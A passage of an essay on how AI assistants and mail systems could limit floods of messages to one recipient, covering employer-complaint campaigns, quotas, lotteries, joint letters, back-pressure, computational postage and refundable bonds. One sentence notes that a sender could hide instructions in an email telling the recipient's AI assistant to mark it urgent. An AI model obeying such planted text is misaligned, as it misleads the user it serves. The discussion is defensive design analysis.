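| Does the message go to the target's home, employer or family? | No | No | No | Yes |

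A higher limit would suit public office-holders better than an exemption, and it is easy to look up whether someone holds office. An exemption would leave an MP like Jess Phillips without protection, and an unpaid village councillor may have no more help with her email than the teacher has.

The purpose of the channel is a better guide than the recipient's identity, because one person can have different channels for different purposes. A legislator's office address exists to receive constituents' views, while her personal mobile number doesn't. Recipients could publish which of their addresses are open to everyone, and assistants could check. Some recipients would avoid criticism by opening none, so office-holders and large companies might have to keep at least one open.

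A limit can't reliably separate petitions from harassment by checking for a request the recipient can grant, such as a vote or a refund. Petitions usually contain one, but an organiser can add "please apologise" to any insult, and criticism of a legislator is legitimate even if it asks for nothing. The teacher could also grant a request to set homework, but 3,000 such requests would take her just as long to read.

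A strict limit is easiest to justify when messages go to someone's home or family. Constituents can reach a legislator at her office, so they lose little if assistants refuse to write to her husband. A limit on such messages doesn't help the teacher, who receives all the emails at her work address.

The emails demanding dismissal look like a petition under every criterion except the last. The school is an institution that accepts complaints from the public and can do what the emails ask, but the emails harm someone other than the recipient.

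### Complaints to an employer

After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, campaigners looked for people who had posted harsh remarks about him and urged others to contact their employers. Vice President JD Vance told listeners to "call their employer". Reuters' *The Charlie Kirk purge* (2025) counted more than 600 people whom employers had fired, suspended, investigated or disciplined, over 350 of them in education. Campaigners typically circulated a screenshot with the employer's phone number, and hundreds of angry or threatening messages followed.

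Some of the posts celebrated the killing, while others only criticised Kirk's politics. Supporters of the firings told Reuters that free speech doesn't mean freedom from consequences, and that people in positions of public trust should meet high standards. A complaint to an employer is also speech. But in at least five cases people were blamed for remarks someone else had made, and even hundreds of complaints don't show that they name the right person.

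In Creston, Iowa, school officials received more than 250 calls and emails in five days, according to the radio station KWIT (2026), after teacher Melisa Crook suggested on Facebook that Kirk's death was a blessing. The district put her on leave and argued that the messages proved she had disrupted the schools. In January 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the district from punishing her further over the comment. Creston News' *Creston teacher favored in judge's ruling* (2026) reports that only one of 104 voicemails appeared to come from a parent or student. The judge gave responses from outside the district no weight as evidence, holding that they "are not probative of disruption".

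Another federal judge reached the opposite result in March. The University of Mississippi had fired an executive assistant who reposted an attack on Kirk, and the judge found that the firing was probably lawful, partly because the public reaction had disrupted her office. *Yet Again with the Heckler's Veto in a Government Employee Speech Case* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that this approach rewards people who want someone fired if they complain often and angrily enough. AI assistants would make it much easier to complain often.

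Two Florida cases suggest that the volume of complaints matters but doesn't always decide the result. In one, a principal received 15 to 20 emails about a teacher's post, and an administrative judge called the disruption "minimal" and recommended reinstating the teacher, according to WUSF's *Florida court says teacher suspended over Charlie Kirk post should be reinstated* (2026). In the other, a school received over 800 emails and 300 Facebook posts about one instructor. The state's case against her still failed in October 2026 because she had posted privately and someone else had spread her words, according to WLRN's *Administrative judge sides with Florida instructor regarding Charlie Kirk post* (2026).

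A limit of 50 a day might have reduced the larger campaigns, but it wouldn't have helped Jana Aldrich, a special education teacher in Iowa. Her employer, a non-profit, fired her after 12 people complained. Iowa Public Radio's *Judge rules in favor of Iowa teacher fired for Charlie Kirk comments* (2026) reports that none of the 12 had children there or any other direct involvement, and that some suggested they would target its funding. Campaigners can also avoid a limit on email. OPB's *She posted about Charlie Kirk’s death. Within eight hours, she was fired* (2025) describes people advising each other to phone employers and leave bad Google reviews.

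Courts can correct some of these decisions, but slowly. Education Week's *Disciplined for Charlie Kirk Posts, These Teachers Fought Back—And Won* (2026) found that most of the lawsuits it examined ended in settlements or rulings that favoured the educators. One of them, a Georgia teacher, waited until July 2026 for a settlement of nearly $300,000.

Providers could adapt the Creston judge's distinction. They would count messages about each person as well as messages to each recipient, let complaints from parents, patients or customers through separately, and combine strangers' complaints about an employee's opinions into one message. Assistants would have to read each message to do this, and they would sometimes misjudge it. For example, an assistant might combine a stranger's report that a school employee has hurt children with complaints about the employee's opinions, when the school needs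 to see that report at once.

The same cases count against the earlier suggestion that Amina write to the school instead, because the teacher could lose her job if the school received 3,000 complaints.

### Using up someone else's places

In an exhaustion attack, opponents use up a recipient's quota so that other people's messages can't get through. Suppose a legislator can receive at most 50 emails a day through assistants. The day before a vote on closing a library, 1,000 people want to ask her to oppose the closure. Supporters of the closure need only 50 people to each send her a polite, trivial email early that morning. Identity checks don't help because all 50 are real people, and none of their assistants breaks a per-assistant rule.

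Blocking her inbox for a week would take 350 people, because the assistants won't write twice to a stranger who hasn't answered. A campaign could still easily find that many. A company could even have its staff fill the quota for its own complaints address. How well the attack works depends on how the providers allocate places in the quota.

**First come, first served** gives the attackers all 50, and it favours fast senders even without an attack.

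**A lottery** makes the attack much more expensive. If A attackers and G genuine senders all ask for B places, and there are too few to go round, the genuine senders get on average

B × G / (A + G)

In the library example, this is 50 × 1,000 / 1,050, or about 48 places. To take half of the 50 places, the attackers would need 1,000 people. However, the providers have to collect requests for a while before each draw, and anyone with fake accounts gets extra tickets. A lottery also gives every reason for writing equal weight, so on the day of the wave, the father whose daughter failed the teacher's class would have no better chance than anyone else.

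**Priority for people with a prior relationship** would help him, as it would in a single provider's queue. If the teacher reserved 20 of her 50 places for people she had corresponded with before, his complaint would fit alongside her ten ordinary emails a day. Similarly, many legislators' offices discard messages from people who aren't constituents, according to Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators*, a summary of research on state legislatures. But a stalker may be a former partner with years of correspondence, so blocking someone should also end their priority. And a journalist who needs an answer today may be a stranger.

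**Exemptions for legal notices and emergencies** are necessary because a delayed notice could make someone miss a deadline. But people would misuse them. If only 2% of the 3,000 falsely marked their emails as urgent, the teacher would get 60 exempt emails, more than her daily limit. Providers could verify courts and hospitals in advance, but not a tenant who serves notice on her landlord herself. Her assistant could send the notice immediately, and the provider could withdraw the exemption from users who abuse it.

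A sensible scheme would probably include exemptions, reserve some places for existing correspondents and fill the rest by lottery. Most of the 3,000 would still have to wait or give up.

### One letter with 3,000 names

The providers could combine the emails instead of choosing among them. In the simplest version, users who make the same objection agree on one text and add their names. Each provider can do this for its own users without sharing a count with its rivals, so the teacher would get five letters. Even if each took five minutes to read, she would finish in 25 minutes instead of 25 hours.

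A digest would preserve more of what people wanted to say. An AI system would list each distinct point and how many people made it. The list would have to include rare points, or the father's complaint about lost work would disappear among 2,000 remarks about good study habits. The senders would also have to trust whoever wrote the digest to describe their views fairly.

An exhaustion attack wouldn't work against a joint letter, because adding a name doesn't take anyone else's place. Attackers could still flood a digest with trivial points or use fake accounts to inflate its numbers.

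The senders would lose their own wording and any realistic hope of a personal reply. They might also lose influence. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that works with the US Congress, surveyed congressional staff in 2005 and published the results in *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*. Only 3% said identical form letters sent by post would have "a lot" of influence on an undecided member, compared with 44% for individual letters. The foundation's later *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* reported that identical email campaigns were becoming less effective.

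Part of the problem was that half the staff in the 2005 survey believed organisations sent form messages without constituents' knowledge or consent, and another quarter weren't sure. A joint letter could reduce that doubt if each assistant asked its user to confirm the text and the provider vouched for the names.

Federal agencies also give mass letters little attention. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), an agency that proposes a major rule may receive thousands or millions of public comments, most of them duplicates. Officials can't properly consider them all, so they give priority to well-resourced parties that might sue. Caputo suggests that AI could help each person explain how the rule affects them, what they dispute and what evidence they have. If assistants asked similar questions before writing to the teacher, people with nothing to add could sign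 the joint letter.

Individual letters probably carried weight in 2005 partly because each one took a constituent some time to write. Once staff know that an assistant can vary the wording in seconds, they may trust individual letters no more than form letters, so the survey is not a good reason for assistants to write 3,000 different letters. A joint letter at least shows honestly that 3,000 people have the same objection.

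## Could the recipient or the platform set the limit instead?

Every email to the teacher arrives at the same mailbox, whether an assistant, a person or a model on someone's home computer wrote it. The company that runs the mailbox can therefore count all 3,000 without asking the five providers for anything. Its count includes the emails that a limit shared by the providers would miss. The company also needs no new record of who writes to whom, because it already stores the messages. If one server accepts all her mail, it can update the count before accepting the next message and so enforce a limit of 50 exactly.

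However, the teacher's email provider can count only her emails, her phone company only her texts, and each social network only its own messages. Software acting for her could add these counts together without her having to give anyone else a list of her addresses.

### What mailboxes do now

Google already limits a Gmail account to receiving 60 emails a minute, 3,600 an hour and 86,400 a day from all senders combined. The daily limit is more than 1,700 times what the teacher can handle. If the 3,000 emails to her arrived evenly over an hour, at 50 a minute, they would all get through.

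If the objections arrived within half an hour, at 100 a minute, she would be worse off. Once an account reaches a limit, Gmail rejects all new mail, typically for about 24 hours, and nobody can recover what it rejected. Emails from parents and colleagues would bounce along with the objections. Anyone who can send her more than 60 emails in a minute can cut her off. The school would at least find out, because administrators get a list of affected users when Gmail rejects 25 or more messages to one person within an hour, according to Google's *Increased visibility into rate-limiting in Gmail* (2018).

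A limit meant to protect the reader would apply only to messages from strangers, and would hold them instead of rejecting them. The mailbox could deliver 50 a day and queue the rest, as a single provider could for its own users. Opponents could still fill all 50 places if the mailbox delivered emails in order of arrival. But it has all the waiting emails, so it could choose among them however the teacher preferred.

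### Strangers, blocklists and friends

Some platforms already let users temporarily shut out strangers. Instagram users can hide comments and message requests from recent followers and people who don't follow them. Twitch, a live-streaming site, has a Shield Mode that lets streamers turn on several restrictions at once when a hostile crowd arrives, such as allowing only followers to chat. A similar control on the teacher's email would stop nearly all the objections. It would let through the father whose daughter failed the class, because he has written before, but it would also block a new pupil's parent.

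Shared blocklists are less useful here. On Bluesky, for example, a user can subscribe to a list that someone else maintains and block every account on it. This helps against people who harass one target after another. The teacher's correspondents have no such history, so they wouldn't be on a list until after they had written to her.

People can also share the work of reading. For *Squadbox*, Mahar, Zhang and Karger (2018) interviewed 18 people who had experienced online harassment and found that they often turned to friends for help. One interviewee forwarded messages unopened for a friend to read. The researchers built a tool that filtered a user's incoming email and sent it to a "squad" of friends, who approved or rejected each message. Messages from trusted senders skipped the check. Users could choose to have rejected messages filed away or delivered with a label. Because harassment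 tended to come in waves, they could also switch the system off between waves.

Mahar and colleagues tested it with five pairs of friends, who coped reasonably well with the loss of privacy. But Engadget (2018) reported that the friends responded more slowly over time and that the people they were helping began to feel guilty. The emails to the teacher would be a much heavier load, since five friends sharing 25 hours of reading would each have five hours of it. If they judged each email separately, they would probably approve nearly all of them, because each is a civil objection.

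### An assistant that reads her mail

An AI assistant could do the squad's reading without making the teacher feel guilty. Gmail and Apple Mail already use AI to summarise messages. Her assistant could also group the 3,000 emails by the point they make, tell her that nearly all concern homework, and show her the father's complaint the same evening. Senders would keep their own wording, and she could open any original to check the summary.

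The assistant would make mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 3,000 emails need her personal attention, and it recognises 95% of those but wrongly selects 2% of the others. It would show her 19 of the 20 and about 60 she didn't need to see. Those roughly 79 emails are more than she can handle in a day, and she would still miss one that mattered.

Senders would also adapt. Their assistants might learn that emails mentioning a child in the class get through, and a hostile sender could hide instructions in an email telling the recipient's assistant to mark it as urgent. Nobody seems to have published a test of such an assistant on a wave of civil messages, so it is hard to say how well one would work.

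### How senders learned to slow down

Back-pressure works earlier than sorting and queuing, which deal with messages already sent. When a recipient is overloaded, it signals this to senders, and well-behaved ones slow down. The internet has relied on a version of this since the late 1980s.

In October 1986, the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson (1988) traced such collapses partly to how computers retransmitted data. Computers send data in packets and resend any packet that isn't acknowledged in time. On a congested network, many packets were late but not lost, so computers sent unnecessary copies, which made the congestion worse.

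Jacobson's remedy used lost packets as a signal. Damage in transit accounted for less than 1% of packets on most routes, so a missing packet probably meant that a queue somewhere had overflowed. Each sender has a window, W, which is the number of packets it may have in transit at once. It adjusts the window as follows:

after a loss: W becomes W/2

after each round trip without a loss: W becomes W + 1

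Queues on a congested network grow exponentially, so senders have to cut back by a fraction rather than a fixed amount. Jacobson tested this rule on four pairs of computers that shared one slow link. Without the rule, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats, compared with 89 of 8,281 when it was used. ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* describes the solution as still in use.

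Each sender follows this rule separately, and it controls the total. This doesn't contradict the indistinguishability argument, because a sender can infer something about everyone else's traffic from its own losses. Amina's assistant gets no such information, because her email arrives just as smoothly on the day of the wave as on a quiet day.

### A busy signal for people who write once

Jacobson's rule also assumes that each sender has a lot to send. Amina has one email, and her assistant can't halve it. Network engineers had the same problem with flash crowds, when huge numbers of people visit one website at once. Mahajan, Bellovin and colleagues observe in *Controlling High Bandwidth Aggregates in the Network* that this congestion comes from a well-defined part of the traffic, which they call an aggregate, and not from any single sender. For example, all the packets going to one address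 would be an aggregate.

Their solution, pushback, has the overloaded router drop some of the aggregate and send a request to the routers upstream to drop some before it arrives. In the teacher's case, her mailbox company would ask the five providers to hold new emails to her. The providers wouldn't need to share their counts with one another, because the mailbox already has the total.

Email has something close to a lost packet. A mail server can refuse a message temporarily, and the sending server then keeps it and tries again later. The teacher's server could use this to limit strangers:

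1. It accepts the first 50 strangers' emails of the day and temporarily refuses the rest.
2. An assistant whose email it refuses picks a random time in the next two days and tries again.
3. After each further refusal, the assistant doubles the period from which it picks, to four days, then eight, and so on.

Once the period reaches 64 days, 2,950 waiting emails would arrive at only about 46 a day. No assistant needs a count of the other senders, and a lone sender's email still goes through immediately. Assistants that draw lots without a signal have to delay everyone, including a lone sender, in case there is a wave.

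Ordinary mail servers also retry later after a temporary refusal, so the method covers people who write their own emails. But these servers usually stop trying after a few days. If they all stopped after five days, the teacher would have received 250 emails and the other 2,750 would bounce. An assistant could instead tell Amina about the delay and ask whether she still wants to send hers.

The mailbox company could also publish a notice that the teacher is accepting no more mail from strangers until a certain date. Assistants could check it before drafting anything. This would save effort, but a notice can be out of date, like a public reply count, so it couldn't replace the refusals. It might also attract harassers by showing them that the pile-on was working, though a notice that gave the date but no reason would reveal less.

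### False signals and senders who ignore them

Source Quench, a message that asked computers on the internet to send data more slowly, is a cautionary example. Computers were required to obey it, but research suggested that it was ineffective and unfair, and attackers could forge it to slow down other people's connections. Gont's 2012 standard, *Deprecation of ICMP Source Quench Messages*, required computers to stop sending these messages and to discard any that arrived for connections using TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic.

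Someone who forged the teacher's notice could block an email from a new pupil's parent. A forged notice before a vote could keep constituents from reaching their legislator. The mailbox company would therefore have to sign each notice cryptographically so that assistants could verify its origin. A signature wouldn't stop a company from falsely claiming that its own complaints address was overloaded. To detect that, someone would have to compare the claim with the server's records.

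Some senders will ignore even a genuine signal. The IETF's *Congestion Control Principles* warns that traffic without proper controls could still cause the internet to collapse, and mentions proposals for routers to detect and penalise such traffic. Jacobson expected routers to protect themselves by dropping most of a misbehaving computer's packets. He thought only routers, "at the convergence of flows", had enough information to share capacity fairly.

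The same division of work would suit email. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 senders ignore the waiting times and retry every minute. With only a notice, the teacher would receive all 300 emails. If her server also refuses everything past the 50th each day, she gets no more than 50 a day whether or not senders cooperate, but the impatient senders could take nearly all the places for six days while the patient ones wait. The server could protect the patient senders by moving anyone who retries too early to the back of the queue.

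### Postage paid in computing time

Another approach is to make the sender's computer do some work for each message. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that it should have to solve a small puzzle before the recipient's computer accepts an email. The puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient's address, so nobody can reuse an answer. In one version, the sender's computer has to find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a large prime. Finding the number takes many multiplications, while checking it takes one.

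Dwork and Naor suggested making the sender's computer solve a puzzle that takes about ten seconds for each email. One computer could then send at most 8,640 emails a day and would need about 116 days to send a million. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, describe the result as proof of effort "just for me and just for this message". They also report a suggestion to base the puzzles on memory speed, which differs less between computers than processor speed does, so that people with old machines don't have to wait much longer than others.

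The 3,000 senders would hardly notice such a puzzle, because each has one email to send and would wait ten seconds while an assistant works in the background. If the largest provider solved the puzzles for all 1,200 of its users, it would need three hours and 20 minutes of one computer's time. The harm in a pile-on comes from many people who each send very little, so it isn't covered by Dwork and Naor's argument that a sender who evades the system does little harm by sending only a few messages. Their argument holds for junk mail, where one sender writes to many people.

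### Refundable bonds

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed a payment that the recipient can return. She publishes a price, φ, and a stranger has to put up a bond of that amount before she will accept his message. After reading it, she keeps the bond or gives it back. If s is what the message is worth to him, c is his cost of sending it and p is the chance that she keeps the bond, he sends the message when

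s > c + pφ

A spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message would give up at a bond of a few cents. A person who is annoyed about homework and has only one message to send might not. Suppose the 3,000 people would pay $2 on average to send their objection, sending itself costs nothing, and the amounts follow an exponential distribution, in which most would pay little and a few a lot. If the teacher keeps every bond, the number who write is

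3,000 × e^(−φ/2)

with φ in dollars. A one-cent bond leaves 2,985 emails and a $1 bond leaves 1,820. Only at about $8.20 does the number fall to 50. If she returned half the bonds at random, she would have to charge twice as much.

In the model that Loder and colleagues use, a recipient who sets her own price for incoming messages does no worse than with free email, since she can set the price to zero. But the model assumes that each message is equally burdensome to read, however many others arrive. At $1 per message, the teacher would receive $1,820 but have 15 hours of reading, which would still delay her ordinary mail.

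A bond that rises with the number of emails would suit a pile-on better. Suppose it starts at one cent each day and doubles after every five strangers' emails. A lone sender risks a cent, while the 51st email requires $10.24. With the same 3,000 people, the emails would stop at about 55, sent by people who wrote early or could afford the bond. The father wouldn't be affected, because he has written to the teacher before, but a new pupil's parent might not get through. The teacher could return the parent's bond, but the parent would first need the money to post it.

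Bonds also may not deter someone who wants to hurt her. Loder and colleagues list hate mail among the messages that people send even though recipients don't want them, and a committed harasser may be willing to pay $10. Some people might provoke outrage to collect the bonds. The blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice objected that the system would cost billions to build and that people would hate it because of the constant fraud.

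### What a filter can't spare her

Even if the teacher's filter works perfectly and she reads only 50 strangers' emails a day, she may still know that thousands more are waiting, and that alone could be upsetting. Her mailbox could hide the number, but some people want to know. A columnist told Mahar and colleagues that she needed to read hostile emails to understand people who disagreed with her, but wanted to choose when.

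Unread messages may also contain real threats. Another of their interviewees wanted to hear immediately about a death threat or a threat to publish her private details, but never to see ordinary insults. A simple queue could leave such a threat unread for two months, so software or a friend would have to check every queued message on the day it arrived.

A filter on the teacher's mailbox also doesn't stop emails to her head teacher or her husband. Some of the people Mahar and colleagues interviewed found that when they locked down one account, the harassment moved to another platform. The school and the husband could set limits of their own, but each limit would count only the messages sent to that mailbox. If ten of her relatives and colleagues each received 40 messages about her, none would reach a limit of 50, even though the total was 400.

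Most of these tools also leave the work to the target. The teacher would have to choose a limit, recruit friends or set a price before the post went viral, when she had no reason to expect trouble. Email providers could spare her this by holding all but the first 50 emails a day from strangers on every personal account, unless the owner turned the limit off. People who run a small business from a personal account would then have to change the setting, but they are more likely than the teacher to expect many emails from strangers.
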